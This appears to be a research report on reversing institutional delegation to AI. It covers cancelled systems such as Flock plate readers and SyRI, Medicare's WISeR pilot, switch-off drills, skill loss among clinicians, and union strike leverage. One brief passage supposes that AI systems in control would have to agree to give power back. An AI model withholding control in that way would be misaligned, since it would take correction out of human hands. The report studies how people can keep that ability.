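| Outcome | Attempts | Share of all 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
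| Still off after two years | 8 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Done by people again | 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. The true rate of full reversal could plausibly be anywhere from about one in twelve to two in five, and the two ends of that range would support very different views of democratic backlash. With 200 attempts and 40 full reversals, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%.

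The same numbers can also go into a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 30% of attempts return the function to people if backlash works, and only 10% do if it fails. The ratio for 4 full reversals in 20 attempts is then:

likelihood ratio = (0.3 ÷ 0.1)⁴ × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)¹⁶ ≈ 1.5

That would raise someone's estimate of the chance that backlash works from 50% to 59%. If the researchers had classified one more case as a full reversal, the estimate would be 85%, and with one fewer it would be 27%. Because one case can change the estimate this much, two people should grade each attempt separately and publish their disagreements.

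### Cases followed through each step

The five cases below all reached the second step, but they ended quite differently.

| System | Switched off | Off after two years | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's benefit fraud detection | 2015 | Yes | People assess fraud, as a 2017 law requires |
| England's exam grading | 2020 | Yes | Teachers set grades, then exams returned |
| Dutch welfare and tax fraud scoring (SyRI) | 2020 | Yes | A later law allows wider data sharing |
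| Spokane's pretrial risk scores | About 2020 | Replaced | Courts adopted another scoring tool |
| San Diego's first streetlight cameras | 2020 | Yes | The city installed new cameras with plate readers |

Michigan fully reversed its automation of unemployment fraud assessments. Its unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013, which reportedly produced false fraud accusations against 40,000 people within two years. Redden and colleagues attribute the end of automated assessments in 2015 to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017, the state legislature passed a law requiring people to do this work, which makes it harder to return quietly to automation.

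England's government reversed its decision much faster. After exams were cancelled, the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers proposed instead. The government abandoned the adjusted A-level grades four days after students received them. It could act so quickly partly because the teachers' original grades were already available.

The Dutch system SyRI combined data from different government bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Privacy and civil rights groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The ruling ended SyRI but not other automated scoring. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law allowing public bodies to pool data to detect crime and fraud, which critics called "Super SyRI". Whether the reversal has lasted therefore depends on how similar a later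 system must be to count as SyRI's return.

In 2017, courts in Spokane, Washington, began using a tool called SAFER to help decide whom to release before trial. After nearly three years of software glitches and staff turnover, officials chose a simpler tool that several other states already used. By contrast, Houston's school district ended its contract for teacher-scoring software in 2016 and did not buy a replacement. Teachers and their union had sued, and a court ruled for them because teachers could not properly challenge their scores.

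San Diego's first network had about 3,000 streetlight cameras, which the city had presented as a way to study traffic and parking. Police began using the footage in 2018, and protests followed. The cameras were turned off in late summer 2020, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras. They were still off two years later, so the attempt passed the third step. But police began using Flock's license plate readers in 2023, and the new network grew to 500 cameras.

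Some reversals of delegation last less than two years. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Two years is evidently too short to judge whether a reversal will last, so researchers should record when a system comes back and keep checking well after the second year.

A method from medical research, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, lets them use recent cases while they wait. Suppose institutions switch off ten systems and one comes back within a year, which leaves nine. Four of those nine have only been off for about a year, so nobody knows yet how their second year will go. Of the other five, one comes back in its second year. The estimated share still off after two years is:

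9/10 × 4/5 = 72%

The figure would be 80% if the recent cases counted as permanent successes and 67% if they were left out. The difference matters for license plate readers because Secure Justice dated 165 of the 214 cancellations it lists to 2026, and none of those can reach the two-year mark before 2028.

### Cities that switched to another supplier

Many cities that left Flock kept reading licence plates. Kenosha, Wisconsin, ended its contract a year early and signed a ten-year, $14.6 million deal with the police equipment company Axon, according to FOX6 News' *Kenosha police ending Flock contract, moving to Axon*. The deal includes 31 fixed plate readers and 100 mobile ones. Denver also moved to Axon but cut its cameras from 110 to 50. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract lapse in July and now plan to install hundreds of Axon readers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa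 Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026).

Residents gained something from these changes, as Kenosha's police chief said the city would give up nationwide searches and share data only within Wisconsin and possibly with one neighbouring county. But Kenosha and Douglas County, Colorado, both signed ten-year contracts, so residents who object to all plate readers may find it harder to remove them. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch to the company's readers because of its privacy controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that government surveillance of people's movements was the problem, whichever company supplied it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona police cancel Flock contracts over data misuse*.

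Other cities have gone further and given up plate readers. Tempe, Arizona, had been testing Axon's readers, but in August it switched off all 33 of its Flock cameras and decided not to hire another company, according to The Blaze's *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (2026). Santa Ana, California, voted 6–0 to end its contracts with both Flock and Motorola. Albany, California, let its Flock contract expire and rejected a Motorola contract for fewer cameras, according to Aleksey's *Flock is out* (2026). Each city had considered another supplier or already had one, so these decisions were about the technology as well as the company.

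Some results are harder to grade because they are temporary, partial or unfinished. Fullerton, California, switched its cameras off for six months. Cleveland renewed its contract but restricted immigration searches and allowed only its own police to use its data, according to UA.News' *Щонайменше 10 органів влади й поліції США обмежили Flock*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. By early December, Columbus, Ohio, had gone no further than its council president's announcement that the city would not renew its contract when it expires on 25 December, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

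### The Medicare prior authorisation pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, provides a current test at national level. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must either seek approval before providing certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, or face a review before Medicare pays. Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests, and Medicare pays them a share of the spending they avert.

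Democrats in Congress have tried to stop Medicare's prior authorization pilot with standalone bills and amendments to spending bills, without success, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot*. In May the Government Accountability Office determined that Congress could overturn the pilot through a special procedure for agency rules. Democrats introduced resolutions to do so, which both chambers would need to pass and the president would need to sign. More than 60 members of Congress also asked Medicare to wind the pilot down by 31 December 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

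The most promising attempt came on 9 June, when the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to bar funding for the WISeR prior authorization pilot. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) describes this as effectively a vote to defund the pilot, but the amendment can't block funding unless Congress passes the bill. The pilot was still running in early November, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The attempt has not reached the first step of a reversal, because nobody with the power to end the pilot has agreed to do so.

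Medicare ordered one of the pilot's contractors to correct its slow reviews, and patients reported waiting weeks or months for care. But the pilot has also reduced use of the treatments it covers. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, and found that steroid injections fell by 15% and the other treatments by about 20%. The researchers don't know whether patients lost wasteful or necessary care. Either way, lower use probably makes the pilot harder to cancel, because ending it would give up any savings.

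Even a successful repeal might not reverse delegation to AI. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior approval before the pilot, and the House amendment would bar similar programmes that introduce it. Ending the pilot would therefore mostly remove a new obstacle to treatment rather than give people back work that AI had taken over. Formally, a clinician already has to approve every denial. Critics doubt that this is enough protection, since busy clinicians may defer to the AI's recommendation. Planted test cases could show whether they do.

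### Who forced the reversal

An agency that drops a system because it doesn't work would probably have done so whether or not the public had any power, so the likelihood ratio of such a reversal is close to 1. The same is true of a company that rehires staff because its chatbot performed badly. Officials' doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in the Data Justice Lab's collection of 61 cases, which makes the collection much weaker evidence for democratic backlash than you would expect from its size.

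What matters most in judging a reversal is whether the people running the system wanted to keep it. In Spokane they did not. Oberlin, Ohio, ended its Flock contract while residents were protesting, but the county sheriff said the reason was a price increase. In Sheboygan, Wisconsin, the police covered at least 15 cameras and asked the council to end the contract because they believed Flock had breached it, according to FOX6 News' *Sheboygan Common Council votes to end Flock camera contract*. These cases provide little evidence about whether voters can overrule an institution that wants to keep using AI.

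Plymouth is better evidence. Its police told the council that the cameras had helped them make arrests, and they defended their data-sharing rules. The council ended the contract anyway, with only the mayor voting against, according to CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock*. The cameras had contributed to a widely reported wrongful stop, but the underlying mistake was an incorrect national database entry made in another state.

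San Diego's second reversal is the strongest of these cases. Police credited the cameras with helping solve 941 cases and make 706 arrests since 2023, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). In October, Mayor Todd Gloria compared limiting the readers to "making life easier for criminals". A month later he promised not to veto the council's decision. By the day after the vote, only two police administrators still had access to the system, and Flock confirmed that week that it had disconnected its services.

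The vote had other causes besides public pressure. The council brought it forward after news that police had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police denied any misuse, but one council member who had backed the system withdrew his support. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) also links the members' changes of position to concerns about privacy and police abuse. Many residents also feared that federal immigration officers could use the data. They objected much more to what people in power might do with the system than to a machine taking over police work. The council kept its authorisation for dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

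Two features of San Diego's politics helped. Campaigners had formed a coalition during the first dispute and still had it when the second began. A local law also requires the council to review surveillance technologies every year, so opponents who lost one vote could expect another. Researchers could compare cities with and without such a law to see whether regular reviews make reversals more likely.

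Poor performance and political pressure can also combine to end a system. Michigan's fraud system and Australia's Robodebt both kept running after their errors became public. Redden and colleagues found that Robodebt lasted nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Poor performance evidently did not end these systems by itself, and the people who sued and campaigned deserve some of the credit. Such a reversal counts as evidence for backlash, particularly if officials knew about the errors and defended the system anyway.

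The cause of a reversal is sometimes disputed. In 2020, Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen. The police chief blamed the budget, but a campaigner against the program thought his group's work was the reason. To judge between such explanations, researchers should look at what officials said and requested before the pressure began. If a department asked for money to renew a system and then cancelled it after protests, pressure is the more likely explanation.

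### Whether victories over weaker systems predict later ones

Most of the completed reversals involved systems that made obvious mistakes. The victims could sue, journalists could report the mistakes, and officials were embarrassed. A more capable system would make fewer mistakes, and the institution would lose more by removing it. People may therefore succeed less often against modern AI than they did against past systems, even if the public remains just as determined.

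An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose opponents tried to remove 20 systems that performed worse than staff and succeeded 10 times, and tried to remove 20 that performed better and succeeded 3 times.

| System's performance | Attempts | Reversals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than staff | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Better than staff | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| All systems | 40 | 13 | 33% |

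If nine in ten future attempts target systems that perform better than staff, the overall success rate will fall to about 19%, even if public opinion and political rights do not change. A forecast based on the historical average would be nearly twice as high.

The plate reader cancellations provide some evidence against this pessimism, since San Diego and Plymouth gave up systems that their police considered useful. But police in both cities can keep working without plate readers, although they expect some investigations to be slower. Joseph Roybal, the sheriff of El Paso County, Colorado, said his officers had the tools, training and experience to find offenders without Flock's cameras. An unemployment agency that had used AI to decide every claim for ten years would find it harder to say the same of its staff. The cancellations show that political opposition can remove effective systems,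 but they don't show that it can remove systems an institution needs to function.

Plate readers would also allow a fairly good test of whether systems that perform well are harder to remove. Many cities use the same technology, and some police departments publish how many cases it has helped solve. Santa Ana reported 55 in six months. Researchers could compare attempts to remove the readers in cities of similar size and politics to see whether opponents succeed less often where the readers help solve more cases. They would need to allow for departments exaggerating their results when a contract is at risk.

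For other kinds of AI, researchers could record how each system performed compared with staff when the attempt began, how many staff could still do the work and who wanted to keep the system. They could use attempts up to 2024 to predict which later ones will succeed, then check the predictions as results come in. If opponents do about as well against capable systems as the older cases predict, the record of past reversals will become much stronger evidence that backlash works. If the predictions are right for weak systems but far too optimistic for capable ones, that record will provide little evidence about whether people can reverse the delegations that matter most.

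## Human capacity to take functions back

San Diego's police could carry on without plate readers, but many institutions would find it harder to manage without their AI systems. Even if the courts, the legislature and an agency's director all want people to take a function back, the agency can do so only if it has fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills, records and legal rights to run the function without the AI system.

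An agency can lose the ability to take a function back without choosing to. Caseworkers retire or take redundancy, and those who remain get out of practice. The AI system may store only a score and a few codes where a caseworker would have written down reasons, so a person who reopens the file finds little explanation of the decision. The supplier may control the software that holds the files, or the agency may have signed a long contract, as Kenosha did for its plate readers. Competition can also discourage companies from returning to human staff, since a firm that does so alone will probably have higher costs than its rivals.

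Boudreaux gave RAND two reasons why a loss of control could become irreversible. People may no longer have the expertise to take over, and removing AI from all the structures that use it would be costly and complex. He also said that AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, but that situation is much more extreme than a benefits office using AI.

### Four measurements of reversibility

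To "benchmark reversibility capacity" (their ability to restore human decision-making), as Moon and Boudreaux recommend, organisations would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", roughly the procedures and bodies through which people reach decisions together. An organisation could turn the recommendation into a benchmark by measuring four things for each function:

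- **Time:** how long people would take, after a switch-off, to handle the normal volume of work to an agreed standard.
- **Cost:** recruitment, training, converting records and leaving the contract, plus any rise in yearly running costs.
- **Quality:** the error rate of the restored service, compared with the AI system's and with that of the staff who did the job before it.
- **Staff share:** the number of current employees who can do the job unaided, divided by the number needed.

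The staff share is the cheapest of these indicators to collect, and small differences in it can matter a lot. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month and each caseworker can decide 100, so it needs 100 caseworkers. It switches off its AI system and starts recruiting at once. Ten newly trained caseworkers start in the fourth month, and ten more start each month after that.

| Staff share at switch-off | First month with enough staff | Claims waiting by then |
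|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5th | 7,000 |
| 40% | 9th | 33,000 |
| 20% | 11th | 52,000 |

Halving the staff share from 80% to 40% makes the backlog almost five times as large. A real office with few experienced staff would do even worse, because those staff would also have to train the recruits. A minister with 33,000 people waiting for money would be under heavy pressure to turn the system back on, so a popular reversal could be undone within months.

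The office could avoid most of the backlog by handing claims back gradually while the AI system decided the rest. It would depend on the supplier's cooperation during the handover, so the exit terms of the contract would be important. If a court ordered an immediate stop, a gradual return would be impossible and the office would need a substitute ready at once, as England had with its teachers' grades.

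### How quickly skills fade

The best evidence on whether experts can still work unaided after using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had 28 years of experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

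The fall in the Polish colonoscopy study comes from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. *Brainrot* (2026) describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned, but that is true only of which patients had AI once the centres owned it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so workload could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to test this.

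*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the study's secondary measures, which did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about 20%, close to the proportional fall in the main result, though the estimate was less certain. Only the number of advanced adenomas stayed flat.

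The detection rate with AI switched on is harder to explain. It was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, which is lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Several groups of doctors responded to the study, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in a letter published under the same title. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

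*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after doctors lose the AI altogether. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
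|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp could plausibly have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%, so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish result looks unlikely. The comparison is rough because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

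Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If this explains the difference, functions would be easier to take back, because skills would return once people used them again. But the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, which did not improve their detection rate.

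*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in unaided detection, using 4,712 matched colonoscopies at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with this problem by defining the loss against what would have happened without AI:

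skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance if the same people had never used it

Suppose unaided accuracy rises from 80% to 81% in offices that use AI, and from 80% to 84% in similar offices that don't. Staff in the first group have improved, but the skilling effect is about minus three points. None of the three colonoscopy studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) rates the Polish result as a "signal", a category for findings from single or easily confounded studies. That rating still seems fair, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make lasting skill loss among experts somewhat less likely.

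Evidence on desk work comes from much shorter experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the better-controlled of two on fractions, participants worked through 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then solved three more alone. On those three, the AI group got 71% right and the control group 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. In the other fractions experiment, the AI group scored 57% and the control group 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group.

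These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the control group got more practice, so the result looks more like a failure to learn a skill than the loss of a professional one. *Brainrot* reports a similar problem in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice programmers, where those with AI understood code less well and were worse at debugging it. Failure to learn matters because an agency's experts eventually retire. The Polish doctors already had decades of practice, but a caseworker who starts in an office where AI decides everything may never learn the job.

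### Running a switch-off drill

Institutions can adopt AI faster than researchers can answer these questions. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 US veterans' facilities that received the technology, and fell slightly at 97 that did not. The Veterans Health Administration then decided to buy it for every facility. Patients will probably benefit, but Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, lists skill loss as an open question, and the agency will soon have no facilities without AI for comparison. It could still collect evidence on skill loss by switching the system off at planned times.

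Airline pilots already practise flying by hand, hospitals rehearse using paper for when electronic records fail, and grid operators test whether selected power stations can restart without outside electricity. Van de Sande and colleagues propose similar practice for medicine, with scheduled "AI-off" periods and separate audits of performance with and without AI. The Polish centres already had a way to schedule such periods, because their AI switched on or off automatically according to the date.

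A benefits agency could run a drill as follows:

1. The agency writes down the volume, error rate and waiting time it would accept, and names someone who can stop the drill.
2. An outside auditor picks the dates and selects claims at random, perhaps 5% of them at first.
3. The agency hides the AI system's scores, summaries and draft letters from staff. The system keeps processing the claims in the background so that supervisors can rescue an urgent one.
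4. The staff who happen to be on duty decide the claims.
5. Reviewers check a sample of decisions without knowing whether a person or the AI made them.
6. The agency records the four measurements and whatever held staff up, such as a missing document or a locked account.
7. It repeats the drill with more claims and for longer, up to a month, and publishes the results.

A one-day drill can show whether staff know how to do the work, but it takes a month-long drill to show whether there are enough of them. Comparing their error rate with the AI's also requires a fairly large sample. If the AI errs in 5% of claims and staff err in 8%, reviewers would need to check about 1,050 AI decisions and 1,050 staff decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

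Hospital and power grid exercises mostly prepare for temporary outages, whereas a reversal is meant to last. The agency would therefore have to estimate some costs separately, including permanent salaries and contract exit fees. The outside auditor matters because managers who want to keep the AI system have a reason to make the drill appear to fail, while those who have cut too many staff have a reason to make it easy.

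### Companies that rehired people

Some companies have inadvertently tested whether they can return work from AI to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. It began with a small pilot of flexible remote work, which he compared to Uber. Customers regained access to people, but Klarna kept the AI assistant and did not promise to restore 700 jobs.

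In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, then apologised within weeks and let the affected staff keep their jobs. The bank could do this easily because the staff had barely left, whereas after two years it would have had to recruit and train new staff.

Both companies changed course after problems with the service or the staffing decision, so the cases are better evidence of fallback capacity than of the power of public opinion. Headlines about rehiring also omit most of what a researcher would need. A full return would mean as many jobs as before, with similar pay and hours and the same authority. In customer service, authority might mean that an agent can grant a refund the AI has refused. Klarna's announcement does not meet the condition on the number of jobs. The Australian bank met that condition for the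 45 staff, but its reversal does not show whether they had as much authority alongside the bot as before.

### Reduced influence and permanent loss

People can have little influence over a function today and still be able to recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. It treats people's current influence and their chance of keeping or regaining it as separate quantities.

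The amount of influence people have given up to AI can be a poor guide to whether they can take it back. If AI decides 95% of an agency's claims but the agency passes a month-long drill without AI every year, people have given up a lot of influence and can take it back. Another agency might use AI for only 30% of its claims, all of them complex disability cases, and have lost every specialist who understood them. That function is much closer to being entrenched, although the second agency would look safer on a measure of AI use.

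An agency that fails a drill may still be able to recover the function by hiring retired caseworkers, borrowing staff from another region or training people from old manuals. Researchers should therefore count qualified people across the whole sector as well as inside each agency, because an agency can't borrow specialists if every region has dismissed them.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a model for calculating the threshold past which dependence on AI becomes irreversible. In the model, people need existing capability and practice to learn, and they forget what they don't use. The model is calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, but the medical evidence is too disputed to support a precise threshold. Repeated drills in taking functions back from AI would give a more useful warning, because an agency could see whether restoring them took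 longer from year to year.

### Whether better AI would make reversal cheaper

More capable AI might also make it easier for people to take functions back. It could tutor each recruit, turn coded records into readable case files, and write software to replace a supplier's system. Restoring a service might then take weeks instead of a year, even with few experienced staff left.

This argument is quite convincing for records and software but less so for skills, because helping people do a task is different from teaching them to do it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found that after its removal they were no better than before they had it, adjusting for differences between patients. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested an assistant that gave users feedback on how they were relying on it. When these users later worked without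 AI, they scored about the same as people who had never had it, so the design seems to have prevented harm without teaching anything extra.

Better AI could also weaken people's reasons to learn. An MIT summary describes a theoretical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, people add to shared knowledge as they learn for their own purposes, and accurate AI advice makes learning less worthwhile. If shared knowledge falls below a tipping point, learning and knowledge decline together, and very accurate AI can leave people worse off than moderately accurate AI. The model contains no data on skill loss, but it suggests that mandatory training slows the decline, which supports requiring caseworkers to pass regular tests without AI help.

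The time it takes to restore a function, tracked over several years of drills, would show whether the optimists are right. Agencies should let recruits use AI for training and converting records, but not for deciding claims. They could also randomly assign some recruits to an AI tutor and others to ordinary training, then compare how long each group takes to pass a test without AI. If restoration times and costs fell even as the staff share shrank, better AI would be making reversal easier. If recruits performed well only while the AI was available, or if agencies only got faster at switching AI suppliers, the functions would still depend on AI.

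## Union bargaining power as AI adoption grows

If an AI system can run a service without most of its staff, it can probably also keep the service going through a strike. Unions get their power from the harm their members can do by stopping work, and from organisation, meaning enough people who will strike together and stay out until the employer gives way. AI mainly threatens the first source of power. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* makes the same point about nationwide strikes.

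### What a strike costs the employer

A simple model shows the size of the effect:

employer's daily loss = V × (1 − s)

Suppose an employer's normal daily output is worth $10 million. If AI and non-strikers can maintain 20% of that output during a strike, the employer loses $8 million a day. If AI raises the share to 70%, the loss falls to $3 million. Union organisation also matters, because every member who keeps working raises the share.

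Strikers also lose money, so their bargaining power depends partly on how their losses compare with the employer's. If 2,000 strikers each give up $300 a day, they lose a total of $600,000. For every dollar they lose, the employer loses about $13 when s is 0.2, but only $5 when s is 0.7. If the company has also cut its workforce to 750, the strikers lose $225,000 a day, and the ratio returns to about 13 even with s at 0.7. The remaining workers may bargain as effectively for themselves as the 2,000 did, but the 1,250 who have gone don't benefit.

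The share of output that an employer can maintain during a strike, s, can differ greatly from the share of tasks that AI performs. If machines do 90% of the work in a port but no ship can leave until people have secured its containers, a strike by those few people stops everything and s is zero. In an office where AI does only 30% of the tasks, managers might be able to cover the rest for weeks, which would keep s high.

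V, the value of normal daily output, can also change. If AI makes the company more productive, each day of lost output costs more. But with s at 0.7, V would have to reach about $27 million for a strike to cost $8 million a day again. A company that can catch up later with overtime loses less than the formula predicts.

Some performers have started to bargain over how much employers can keep producing during a strike. Under the 2026 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, producers may not use an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). In July 2025, video game performers won the right to suspend consent for new AI-generated material during a strike, TRT World reported. If replicas would have let a studio maintain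 half its output during a strike and the clause cuts that to a fifth, a studio that normally produces $10 million of output a day would lose $8 million a day instead of $5 million.

### Why membership is a poor measure

In the US, 14.7 million workers belonged to a union in 2025, or 10.0% of employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 20.1% in 1983. Union contracts also cover 1.8 million people who did not report belonging to a union, which brings total coverage to 16.5 million, or 11.2%. That total is the highest in 16 years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025*. But the membership and coverage rates each rose by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the government shutdown prevented the October survey, so the change could easily be noise.

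The national rate also averages over large differences between sectors. About a third of public employees belong to a union, compared with only 5.9% of private employees. Much of the work in finance, insurance, and professional and technical services happens on a computer, and AI can already do a good deal of it. Union membership in these industries is 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.3% respectively, so most of these workers have no union for AI to weaken.

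Union membership can rise while bargaining power falls. The Economic Policy Institute found that the unionised share of federal workers rose from 29.9% to 31.1% in 2025, the largest increase since 2011. That year, President Trump issued an order removing collective bargaining rights from much of the federal workforce. People may well join a union because they feel threatened. In the model, a union could recruit everyone at a company and still lose most of its power if s rose from 0.2 to 0.7.

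A union's income can be misleading too. American shippers have paid dockworkers a "container royalty" since 1960 to make up for jobs lost to shipping containers. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, collects 10% of these royalties as dues but only 0.9% of regular pay, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The ILA's income could therefore rise with cargo volume even if its membership fell.

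The model suggests tracking membership alongside three other indicators.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and coverage | Share of workers in a union or under its contract, by industry and AI use | Doesn't show whether a strike would hurt |
| Strike outcomes | Demands won in workplaces with high and low AI adoption | Unions avoid strikes they expect to lose |
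| Output during strikes | Output on strike days divided by normal output, which gives s | Employers have reasons to exaggerate or conceal it |
| AI clauses | Number won, enforced and renewed | Some ban things the employer never planned to do |

Strike outcomes need the most careful interpretation. Suppose unions in 100 workplaces with low AI adoption strike 20 times and win 12, while unions in 100 workplaces with high adoption strike five times and win three. The success rate is 60% in both groups, but unions in the first group won four times as many strikes. Researchers should therefore also record negotiations that ended without a strike, and what the workers got from them.

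Strong unions may cause automation. Labor Notes reports that port employers want automated equipment partly to "blunt the effect of job actions". If companies automate most where strikes hurt most, unions in automated workplaces could look strong because they were strong before the automation.

Research on ports has focused on jobs and productivity. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found that the ten largest US container ports all use some automation, with mixed effects on performance. According to SupplyChainBrain, a report commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union concluded that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs. Employers prefer a study co-written by Michael Nacht of the University of California, Berkeley, which found that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between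 2015 and 2021. Both findings could be true, since an efficient terminal can attract cargo from its neighbours while using less labour per container.

Neither study measured how much cargo would move during a strike. Los Angeles and Long Beach could provide that evidence, because automated and conventional terminals there operate under the same union contract, which expires on 1 July 2028. If a dispute stopped work, researchers could compare how much of its normal cargo each kind of terminal handled.

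### Hyundai's strike over robots

Hyundai's workers in South Korea struck in 2026, partly over the company's plan to introduce Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and then gradually elsewhere. In January the union warned that "not a single robot can be deployed" without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). In June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a walkout, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

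The strikes began in July and included the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. They disrupted production for about 120 hours, and Hyundai lost output of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). A second Korea Times article that day, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026), put the lost sales at just over 1 trillion won.

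The higher estimate works out at 460 vehicles lost per hour of disruption. If the plants normally built, hypothetically, 500 an hour, s would be 0.08. But the industry sources may have just multiplied the lost hours by the usual rate of production. That would assume s was zero, so their figures couldn't be used to measure it.

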